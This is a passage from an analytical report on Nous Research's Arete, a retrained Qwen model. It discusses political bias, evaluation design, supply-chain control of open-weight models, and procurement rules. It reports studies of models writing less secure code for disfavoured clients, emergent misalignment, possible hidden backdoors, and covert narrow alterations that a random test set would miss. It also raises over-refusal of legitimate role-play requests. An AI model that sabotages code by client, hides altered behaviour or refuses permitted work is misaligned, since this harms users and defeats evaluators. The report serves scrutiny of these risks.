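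Luria describes the experiment as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. That is probably true, because Hirundo ran the model itself, without an outside filter, but it doesn't establish whether political training put the vulnerability there. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study can't show whether anyone did so deliberately. Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the original findings, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports no third-party replication as of 1 November.

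### Whether censorship and insecure code go together

CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment as a possible mechanism. This is the tendency of a model trained on something narrow to behave badly in unrelated ways. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code began to give hostile answers to ordinary questions. In CrowdStrike's hypothesis, a model that has learned to describe the Falun Gong negatively might associate the name with bad things in general, and then write worse code for a client with that name. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

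If this is the mechanism, models that censor more should usually write worse code for clients the Chinese government dislikes. But Booz Allen found that Kimi K2.5's code was no worse for an American agency, even though the model refused politically sensitive tasks about as often as the other Chinese models. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, a version of Llama trained on R1's answers, often showed even stronger bias in its code than R1 did. This also fits the theory poorly, because the honesty study discussed earlier left out a Llama model of this kind for telling far fewer political falsehoods than R1. The two studies may have used different versions, but a model's political answers seem to be a poor guide to bias in its code.

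There is better evidence that Qwen's political training affects some work outside chat. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) describes Hirundo's tests of small models that decide which requests an AI system may handle. On a 100-point scale, Cloudflare's Qwen-based model rated requests about China 15.8 points more worthy of restriction than similar requests about other places. For an OpenAI model that does the same job, the difference was −0.2. Hirundo's correction reduced the bias by 46% to 82% in the 17 models it patched. But blocking a request because it concerns China is much closer to political censorship than omitting a check of who owns a piece of text.

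### How to test Arete

Nous compared Arete with Qwen on two benchmarks, but neither shows whether the client affects the security of the code. On Terminal-Bench, for example, an app can pass the automated checks while leaking its users' data. Hirundo and Booz Allen tested Qwen3-Coder, not Qwen3.8-27B, so the model Nous retrained may not have had the weakness. If it did, the retraining may or may not have removed it.

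A useful test would compare Qwen3.8-27B, Arete and the control model suggested earlier, a copy of Qwen trained on Inkling's answers to non-political questions. Each model would build apps for American and Chinese clients of the same type, on tasks chosen in advance, and testers would then attack the apps. Nous's theory predicts a security gap between the American and Chinese clients' apps when Qwen or the control builds them, but little or no gap when Arete does. To detect a 10-point reduction in the gap four times out of five, the testers would need about 750 apps per client from each model, roughly four times as many as Hirundo used for each contractor.

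Researchers could also try to create the problem by training another model, such as Google's Gemma, on the Qwen answers in Nous's training pairs that repeat the official line. If Gemma then wrote less secure code for American clients, and a copy trained on Inkling's answers to the same prompts didn't, that would be strong evidence that political training alone can cause the effect.

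## The choice of "Western values" and how it was received

Nous Research mainly aimed to reinforce "Western values" in Qwen, but it doesn't define the phrase where it explains its reasons or describes its evaluation. According to a short EconoTimes news item, *Nous Research Reports Arete-27B Propaganda Measure at 1% After Training* (2026), the company had "Western liberal norms" in mind. The article doesn't list these norms, and the wording may be the reporter's own.

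The evaluation's seven "value categories" are the closest thing to a working definition of "Western values". The model's name doesn't define them. Arete is an ancient Greek word for excellence or virtue, which Nous explains as the full realisation of a person's or thing's potential, and a Confucian scholar could share that ideal. The words "democracy" and "freedom" aren't enough to define Western values either, since both are on the Communist Party's list of core socialist values.

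### What counts as a right answer

In all seven categories, the right answer states the required facts without adopting the Chinese government's account or endorsing its actions. For each category, the table below gives a fact of this kind and a question that would test a value more directly. The facts are real, but neither column comes from Nous's test.

| Category | A fact that an answer might need to state | A question about values on the same subject |
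|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | Hong Kong's *Apple Daily* closed in 2021 after police arrested its editors and froze its assets | Should newspapers be free to publish state secrets? |
| State ideology | China's constitution has included Xi Jinping's political ideas since 2018 | Should a state promote any official belief? |
| State versus free market | In 2021 the government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects | Should governments limit profits in education? |
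| Education | A 2023 law requires schools to provide patriotic education | Should schools teach love of country? |
| Data privacy and surveillance | A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work | When should police be able to read private messages? |
| Democracy | In 2021 Beijing cut the directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from 35 to 20 | Should judges be able to overrule an elected parliament? |
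| The environment | In 2015 Chinese websites removed *Under the Dome*, a documentary about air pollution | Should people pay more for fuel to limit climate change? |

People in Western countries disagree about every question in the right-hand column. A French socialist and a Texan libertarian would probably disagree about profits in education, but both could accurately describe what the Chinese government did to tutoring companies. A model can get full marks on "state versus free market" without expressing a view on free markets, although the name suggests that the right answer favours them.

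A model can get full marks without expressing any Western value. An encyclopedia article with no opinions would score 5 for facts and 0 for propaganda. So would an answer that called for absolute monarchy, provided it gave the facts and didn't side with the Chinese state. A passionate defence of press freedom would score 0 for facts if it left out the arrests and the frozen assets. Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged only 0.19 points more for facts than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but that doesn't mean the two models have similar values.

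The propaganda score involves a value judgement, since approval of the Chinese state's conduct counts against an answer. The test therefore measures both accuracy and distance from the Chinese government. PyTorchKR drew a similar distinction a week after the release, describing Arete by what Nous had measured instead of by the announcement's title. Vals AI's study is clearer on this point, since Ozerov states its "Western liberal-democratic perspective".

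Arete may still have picked up Western values in training. Inkling's 29,236 accepted answers probably contain judgements as well as facts, and supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce both. Researchers could test this by giving Qwen and Arete questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries whether private or state ownership of business should grow, and whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good. If Arete's answers were closer than Qwen's to those of Americans and Germans, that would partly support the title. If they were closer only to those of Americans, "American values" would be a better description.

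### The argument for many viewpoints

Nous Research argues that the leading AI companies share a worldview and that all of them have shown political bias. This matters more as people use agents to find facts and make judgements, because agents with the same bias tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a company has three agents check a claim and accepts the majority verdict, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single agent. If they behave identically on half of the claims and independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time. So even partly shared bias removes much of the benefit of using several agents, and the company may not notice because the agents agree.

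Nous's remedy is open weights, which let people who dislike a model's outlook retrain it. The company adds that this depends on firms like itself that know how to retrain models. This claim is self-serving but partly true, since most people who download a model have never trained one.

Nous's own results are not enough to support the premise that the leading labs share a worldview. The American and French models in its comparison all had propaganda rates below 1%, but they may agree about Chinese censorship simply because the facts are clear. A shared bias would make them wrong in the same direction. Osmonbekov (2026) provides better evidence, reporting that GPT-4o and Claude Opus both shift towards Beijing when they answer in Chinese. Agents built on these models might well make the same mistakes when they work in Chinese, even though the models come from competing companies.

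However, Arete is an awkward example of diversity because Nous used one American lab's model as the teacher and another's as the judge. Razzaq writes approvingly that Arete's political framing "now matches Western models", but by Nous's own argument this similarity is a drawback as well as a benefit.

The original Qwen is a poor source on Chinese censorship, but it may not share every mistake that American models make on other subjects. When Qwen and an American model disagree, the user has a reason to check. Training on Inkling's answers could have removed some of those differences along with the propaganda. Researchers could measure this by asking Qwen, Arete and Inkling the same questions on subjects unrelated to China and counting how often each pair gives the same wrong answer. If Arete shares more wrong answers with Inkling than Qwen does with Inkling, the retraining has made the models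 more likely to fail in the same way.

Nous can reasonably reply that a falsehood isn't worth keeping for the sake of variety, and that the argument for diversity is about the method, which other groups can use with different answers. A second model trained on answers from a French teacher model would support that argument much better than Arete does alone. If the two models gave noticeably different accounts of surveillance or state ownership, that would also show there is more than one Western outlook.

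Nous thanks Alibaba for supplying "the raw materials" and says labs and researchers should keep making models that reflect their own values. Taken literally, that principle also covers Alibaba, whose original Qwen could count as a Chinese company's model with Chinese values. Nous could reply that Alibaba was following regulations, not expressing its own views, and that Chinese citizens never got to choose the official line. That is a good reply, but it relies on a view about how a society should arrive at its values. Nous would need to defend that view, as well as diversity, to explain why Qwen needed correcting.

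### From neutral alignment to a named set of values

Nous used to describe its models very differently. When it released Hermes 3 in August 2024, it said, in a passage Willison quotes, that the training data "aggressively encourages" the model to follow its instructions exactly. The values were largely up to whoever wrote those instructions, so a user could ask for a Marxist economist or a conservative judge.

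In 2025 Nous Research presented Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned", and described the whole Hermes line as "user-aligned". *Introducing Hermes 4.3* then claimed the best result of any popular model on RefusalBench, a test of how readily models answer requests that others often refuse. Nous presented this as evidence that the model was helpful and aligned to "the user's values", whereas with Arete the company chose the values itself.

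Nous Research had already stated a political aim before Arete, when its website gave its mission as advancing "human rights and freedoms" through open models. On the same page, it promised infrastructure for "unbiased training". Nous may have seen no conflict between the two if it regarded support for human rights as a condition of fair training rather than as a bias.

The old and new positions are also more compatible than their slogans make them sound. Even a model that follows every instruction must have a default for users who give none, and Qwen's default on Chinese politics was often the Chinese government's line. Nous could correct that default and still let users ask for something else. But a default can be both "neutral" and "Western" only if the Western view is neutral, which many people outside the West would dispute.

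Nous doesn't mention Hermes or neutral alignment in its reasons for making Arete. The closest it comes to an explanation is saying that labs should build models that match their own values and worldviews. It also puts "biases" in quotation marks when describing what it changed in Qwen, perhaps to acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a bias, but it doesn't elaborate.

Nous probably had a commercial reason as well. It notes that the US government has restricted federal use of Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. In May 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that people greatly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese, even if they run them on their own computers. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes Lambert on one of the worries, the "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western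 business systems". A model advertised as having Western values would appeal to these customers.

But retraining doesn't remove the cause Lambert identifies. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't conclusively rule out hidden behaviour, such as a tendency to put backdoors in code. Nous started from Alibaba's weights, so a company that rejected Qwen for this reason would have nearly the same reason to reject Arete.

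It is also unclear whether users can still steer Arete as they could steer Hermes. A teacher running a diplomacy exercise might ask for a speech on Taiwan by a Chinese ambassador. A good answer to this legitimate request would present the official line persuasively. After training on tens of thousands of answers that reject that line, Arete might refuse or interrupt the speech with corrections. Nous could check by running Arete and Qwen on RefusalBench and on a few hundred requests like the teacher's. If Arete did worse, the retraining would have taken away some of the freedom that Nous promised users with Hermes.

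### Press and community reaction

The release drew little reaction. Razzaq covered it favourably the next day for the trade site MarkTechPost, but listed the 216 answers that scored 0 for facts as the worst result. On 8 November EconoTimes published a few paragraphs that attributed the figures to Nous. Webrazzi's *Nous Research'ün Batılı değerlerle yeniden eğittiği Çin merkezli Qwen modeli* (2026), from a Turkish technology news site, followed on 9 November and also attributed the figures to the company. The story reached several countries within a few days but received little independent scrutiny.

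PyTorchKR published a more careful account on 13 November, for developers who build on Chinese models and worry about the political outlook of their products. It questioned the title and warned that Nous hadn't published results in Chinese or Korean. On the coding studies that Nous cites, it noted Hirundo's commercial interest and Booz Allen's recommendation to ban untrusted AI models from the US government and critical infrastructure. Neither point shows that the findings are wrong, but someone who read only Nous's announcement could easily miss both.

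Academic researchers, Chinese commentators and Alibaba don't seem to have responded in any detail by early December. Alibaba's Qwen team had also been silent about the October measurements by Interpretic and Hirundo, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. The silence is poor evidence of what the company thinks of Arete, because defending Qwen's answers would draw foreign customers' attention to them, and welcoming the correction might cause trouble with regulators at home.

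### Correction or a new slant

With so little public debate, the best arguments on each side come mostly from the wider dispute over Chinese models. Supporters can say that correcting a falsehood isn't ideological. If police froze a newspaper's accounts and the paper then closed, that is true in both Beijing and Washington, and many of the people who first reported such events were Chinese journalists. Some of the required facts come from official translations of China's own laws. Supporters can also point to a larger worry. Albergotti reports that, according to CTGT founder Cyril Gorlla, American officials fear mass use of Chinese models could gradually lead society to adopt Beijing's worldview. If that fear is justified, leaving Qwen unchanged would also be a political choice.

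Critics can accept every required fact and still object to how Nous selected the facts. All the prompts in its evaluation concern subjects that the Chinese government censors or explains with an official story, so accurate answers will often reflect badly on the government. The judge penalises approval of the government but not unfair condemnation. A user in Jakarta who downloads Arete gets an American model's account of China, and may think it is neutral because Nous has advertised the removal of propaganda. Noam Chomsky similarly argued that people can easily recognise a state's official doctrine as propaganda, but find it harder to notice the shared assumptions of a free press.

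Supporters have the better case on most of the test, because most prompts ask for a documented fact, and a model that starts stating such facts has become more accurate whatever its political slant. The critics' case is stronger on the framing prompts, where a favourable remark about a policy may be an ordinary opinion. Their case is strongest on anything Arete learned from Inkling that Nous didn't measure, since nobody knows how Arete now describes Western governments.

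The title makes the supporters' case harder to defend. In 2013 the Communist Party's leadership circulated an internal directive, known as Document No. 9, warning officials against Western constitutional democracy, "universal values" and Western ideas of journalism. The Party has long argued that such ideas are foreign to China. Nous unintentionally supports that argument by presenting accurate answers about Chinese censorship as "Western values". It also overlooks people in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, who live in non-Western democracies and have at least as much reason to want those answers.

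## Who controls the values of open-weight models

Nous could put values it chose into Qwen because Alibaba had published the weights, and anyone who downloads Arete can replace those values. But most people use a model through a product that one company built and that often runs on another company's servers. Both companies can also change the model's answers.

### From the developer to the user

The table below shows how a model like Qwen3.8-27B gets from Alibaba to the person who reads its answers. The costs are based on an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

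| Who | What they can change | Approximate cost | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer, such as Alibaba | Everything, including the pretraining text | $12 million for pretraining | Its own data and training |
| Fine-tuner, such as Nous | The weights, through further training | Under $200 for the final run | Its own examples, and the answers before and after |
| Hosting company | Hidden instructions, filters and the version it runs | Very little | Whether its file matches the published one |
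| Business that deploys the model | The choice of model, its instructions, the documents it sees, and further training | From an hour's work to a full training run | Answers on its own tasks |
| User | The wording and language of the question | Nothing | Single answers, against other sources |

The pretraining figure assumes 36 trillion tokens, as for Qwen3. Nous's figure covers eight processors for a working day and excludes generating the teacher model's answers and any failed runs. Even so, changing a model's political answers is thousands of times cheaper than building the model. Alibaba makes most of the decisions at the start, but it can't alter or recall copies people have already downloaded.

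A hosting company can change a model's answers without changing its weights. Testers for the Psychological Defence Agency put the same questions to two versions of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking. The downloadable version, which had no internet access, kept closely to the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website could search the web and gave balanced answers on some of these subjects, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Moonshot had also trained the website version further, so the test can't separate the effects of search, training and filtering. Still, testing only the downloadable version could give a badly wrong idea of what the website's users see.

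Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of a congressional report. Alibaba doesn't see these conversations because, as Nathan Lambert points out in the passage Willison quotes, weights alone can't send anything back to their creators.

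A guest who asks Airbnb's assistant about a refund is unlikely to find out that Alibaba trained the model behind it. Licences such as Apache 2.0 require a notice with every distributed copy of the weights, but not when a business only sends users the model's answers. The maker of the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Slashdot, but the model's name doesn't show this.

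### How many people use Chinese models, and in what form

People downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face about 2.045 billion times in 2026 up to August, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT). That is nearly five times the figure for Google's models and nine times Meta's. The figure of 3 billion downloads in six months comes from Rai's Fortune story, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), which seems to have misdescribed it. CCPIT gives 3 billion as the total to date across all platforms, which fits the other counts better.

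*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a narrower count, covering about 1,500 of the main open language models. It found that Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times by March 2026, up from 97 million a year earlier, while American models had been downloaded 723 million times. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million downloads. Lambert and Brand warn that, even apart from automated downloads, a company serving millions of people may download a model only once.

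Usage data don't have that problem, but they cover fewer people. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies, Chinese models produced 72.7% of the tokens from leading open models in January 2026. DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares there. Qwen is strongest in small models that people download and adapt.

Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as counting 151,448 models based on Qwen, with around 200 more appearing each day. Alibaba claims twice as many. But a model based on Qwen hasn't necessarily been retrained. For the most downloaded Qwen model in August 2025, Ito and Takaguchi list 468 merges (combinations of several models' weights), 48 compressed copies and only 115 fine-tunes. A compressed copy should answer political questions much as the original does, and a fine-tune for legal research or customer support probably wasn't meant to change those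 answers.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people use Qwen unmodified, but Ito and Takaguchi's data give a rough idea of public downloads. The 19 Japanese derivatives they found had 133,504 downloads in total, while Alibaba's own Qwen models had 444 million, about 3,300 times as many. The derivatives counted come from only one country, and private modifications like Airbnb's aren't included, but the gap is so large that most downloads are probably of Alibaba's own versions.

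Arete corrects a small part of what people use. Nous retrained a 27-billion-parameter model, but models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

### What Japanese developers inherited

Ito and Takaguchi also tested whether retrained models keep Alibaba's political behaviour. They asked 25 models 300 questions in Chinese from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to check compliance with the content rules. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model".

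The 17 Chinese models used such phrases in 40.7% of their answers, and four of Meta's Llama models did so in 5.8%. Four versions of Qwen from Japanese companies averaged 11.7%, but two scored 0%, one 11% and one 35.7%, close to the Chinese average. The developers had trained all four further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi couldn't tell why this had removed the behaviour from only some of them. The four may have started from different versions of Qwen, whose own rates ranged from 29.7% to 67%.

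The keyword search is a crude measure. It misses answers that state the official line fluently, and at least one Chinese model, Baichuan 7B, also scored 0%. It also counts reasonable refusals, because some of the questions are requests for help with spreading false information. But the researchers also read the answers and confirmed that two of the Japanese models had lost much of their political slant. A third model's answer called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution.

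The Psychological Defence Agency describes a similar case involving Abeja, a listed Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia. Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5 and received 100 million yen from Japan's economy ministry for its work on new models. Testers asked the model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang. After several attempts it replied in Chinese, and in one answer it wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Testers also asked about the islands that Japan and China both claim, and adding the Chinese name to a question that used the Japanese one was enough to make the model include China's claim.

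According to the agency, the cost of retraining discourages developers from doing it thoroughly. Nous's run weakens that explanation, at least for a model of this size. More likely, a company building a model for Japanese factories never notices the problem because it has no reason to ask the model about Xinjiang.

### Installing any other viewpoint

If training on about 50 million tokens can remove one government's line from a model, training on a similar number can probably install another's. The experiments on Llama and on deliberately censored models, described earlier, showed that training can install a line as well as remove one.

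A government that wanted to justify closing newspapers could use Nous's published pairs as a template, writing new prompts and having a language model produce the answers it wants. Generating 35,000 answers of the usual length would take about 32 million tokens, which would cost around $100 at $3 per million.

The views of governments other than China's may already have entered models in this way. The Psychological Defence Agency reports local adaptations of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights.

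A hidden change would be much harder to detect than the one Nous announced. Testers know what the Chinese government says about Taiwan, so they know what to ask. Someone who wanted to deceive users could alter only the answers on a single border dispute or one company's safety record, perhaps in just one language. If the change affected one question in 10,000, a random set of 803 questions would have a 92% chance of missing it. The model's benchmark scores would look normal. With around 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, few will get a careful political test.

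### Whether published data and tests are enough

Nous has published more than most developers, so outsiders can do some kinds of checks. They could read all 29,236 accepted answers in the training data, but at three minutes each, this would take one person about nine months of full-time work. Searching for particular subjects, or having a language model flag odd answers, would be quicker but less reliable.

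An outsider could repeat Nous's training and compare the result with Arete. If the two models answered questions on a subject very differently, Nous might have trained on something it didn't publish. Small differences would be weak evidence of this, since two runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights. The comparison would reveal a hidden change only if someone asked about the subject it affected.

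Anyone with both files can subtract Qwen's weights from Arete's to see which ones changed and by how much, though not what the changes mean. The same method could also help show whether a renamed model came from Qwen, because retraining as light as Nous's leaves most weights nearly unchanged. A customer who can only use a model through a website can't make this comparison.

None of these checks covers Alibaba's part of the training, because Alibaba hasn't published its data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that when developers withhold data and code, their decisions "become the defaults downstream". It also says that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so a few developers set the defaults for many products.

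A published test also becomes less useful over time, because later developers can train on its questions, deliberately or by accident, and score well without changing much else in the model. A government or large company that relied on such scores would need its own unpublished questions as well.

Publication therefore protects well against careless or openly biased retraining, provided someone checks what is published, but poorly against deliberate deception.

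### Why one retraining isn't a lasting remedy

Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, according to Rai, and Nous has corrected one. The propaganda also returns with every new release. ReAligned-Qwen3.5 appeared in March 2026, and by November Nous was working on Qwen3.8. Users of a retrained model have to choose between keeping it and moving to a newer Alibaba model that still repeats the Chinese government's positions.

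Repeating the work should be cheap when the training data already exist, but it may not always succeed. The hobbyist's data fixed the answers to every test question on Qwen3.6 but barely improved Qwen3.8. Someone has to test each new version, and a company that trains Arete further has to test the result too.

Retraining also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. If Alibaba stopped publishing, Arete would keep working, but Nous would need a different base model to build a stronger successor.

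A buyer can't easily confirm how much of Qwen's original bias remains in Arete. Ozerov found traces of it in other retrained Qwen models. A bank in Singapore, for example, would have to test Arete in its own languages and on its own documents, and it would still only know about the subjects it had tested.

### What governments have restricted

American restrictions began with DeepSeek's app. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia restricted its use by state employees or on state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). New York's governor cited censorship as well as surveillance, but a ban on the app doesn't cover weights run on a separate computer.

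Congress used broader terms in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. Section 1532 covers AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent fund, High Flyer, and AI companies that are on certain government lists or subject to foreign influence, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Defense Department had 30 days to remove such AI from its systems, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. AGORA also lists a separate measure for intelligence agencies that covers the DeepSeek application and any successor.

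In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products developed using DeepSeek. China objected (SecurityWeek, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026). The United States had cited servers in China and the risk that China would obtain sensitive data, among other reasons (Chan, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, 2026). Neither of these two reasons applies to weights that an agency runs on its own computers.

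R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, tests whether these rules distinguish a modified model from the original. The state bans on the app wouldn't cover it. The Homeland Security order seems to cover it, however well the retraining worked, because Perplexity developed it using DeepSeek's model. Under Section 1532, lawyers could argue about whether DeepSeek or Perplexity "developed" it.

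Arete contains nothing from DeepSeek, so its position depends on how the government treats Alibaba. From 30 June 2027, the Defense Department may not buy goods or services that include a listed Chinese company's products, even through a supplier, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026). If Alibaba is on the list by then, a contractor that uses Arete will probably have a problem. As these sources describe them, the rules depend on who made a model or where it came from, so Arete's scores on political tests would not change the outcome.

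In Japan, by contrast, some of the derivatives that Ito and Takaguchi identified are registered as "domestic base models" in government-backed projects. An American agency may treat a retrained Chinese model as Chinese while a Japanese agency treats it as Japanese, but users can't tell from either label how the model answers.

American rules on political neutrality apply to a model's answers. A July 2025 executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The 2026 defence act also prevents the government from directing vendors to alter models because of their viewpoint, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, which is a weak source for a point of law. Accurate answers about Hong Kong should satisfy a neutrality rule, but a model that gives them might have more difficulty complying if its developer advertises it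 as reinforcing "Western values".

Private companies remain free to use Chinese models. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a policy of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

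### A usable base or a continuing risk

The case for using modified Chinese models is mostly practical. They are cheap and capable, and a company can change what it dislikes about them. According to Slashdot, Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong is among the American executives who recommend them for saving money. The Chinese government's position on Taiwan hardly matters for an assistant that handles refunds, and a company can test the answers that do matter to its customers.

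The congressional committees compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is imperfect because replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment, but the committees say it can still take months. A model can also spread under new names into products whose buyers don't know its origin. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Retraining on political answers does little to address this, because developers can't test for behaviours they haven't thought of.

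Retraining may even increase the dependence that worries the committees. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By correcting the model's answers about China, Nous gives companies that disliked Qwen's politics a reason to use a model built on it, and Alibaba gains more developers who build on its work.

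The choice of model depends on what the buyer needs. A school that wants frank answers about China could use Meta's Muse Glimmer, which did about as well as Arete on Nous's own test and doesn't come from a Chinese company. A business that needs a local model to operate software has more reason to consider Arete, because Nous chose Qwen for its ability, which the retraining seems to have preserved. The law may bar a defence contractor from using Arete regardless of how it answers questions about China.
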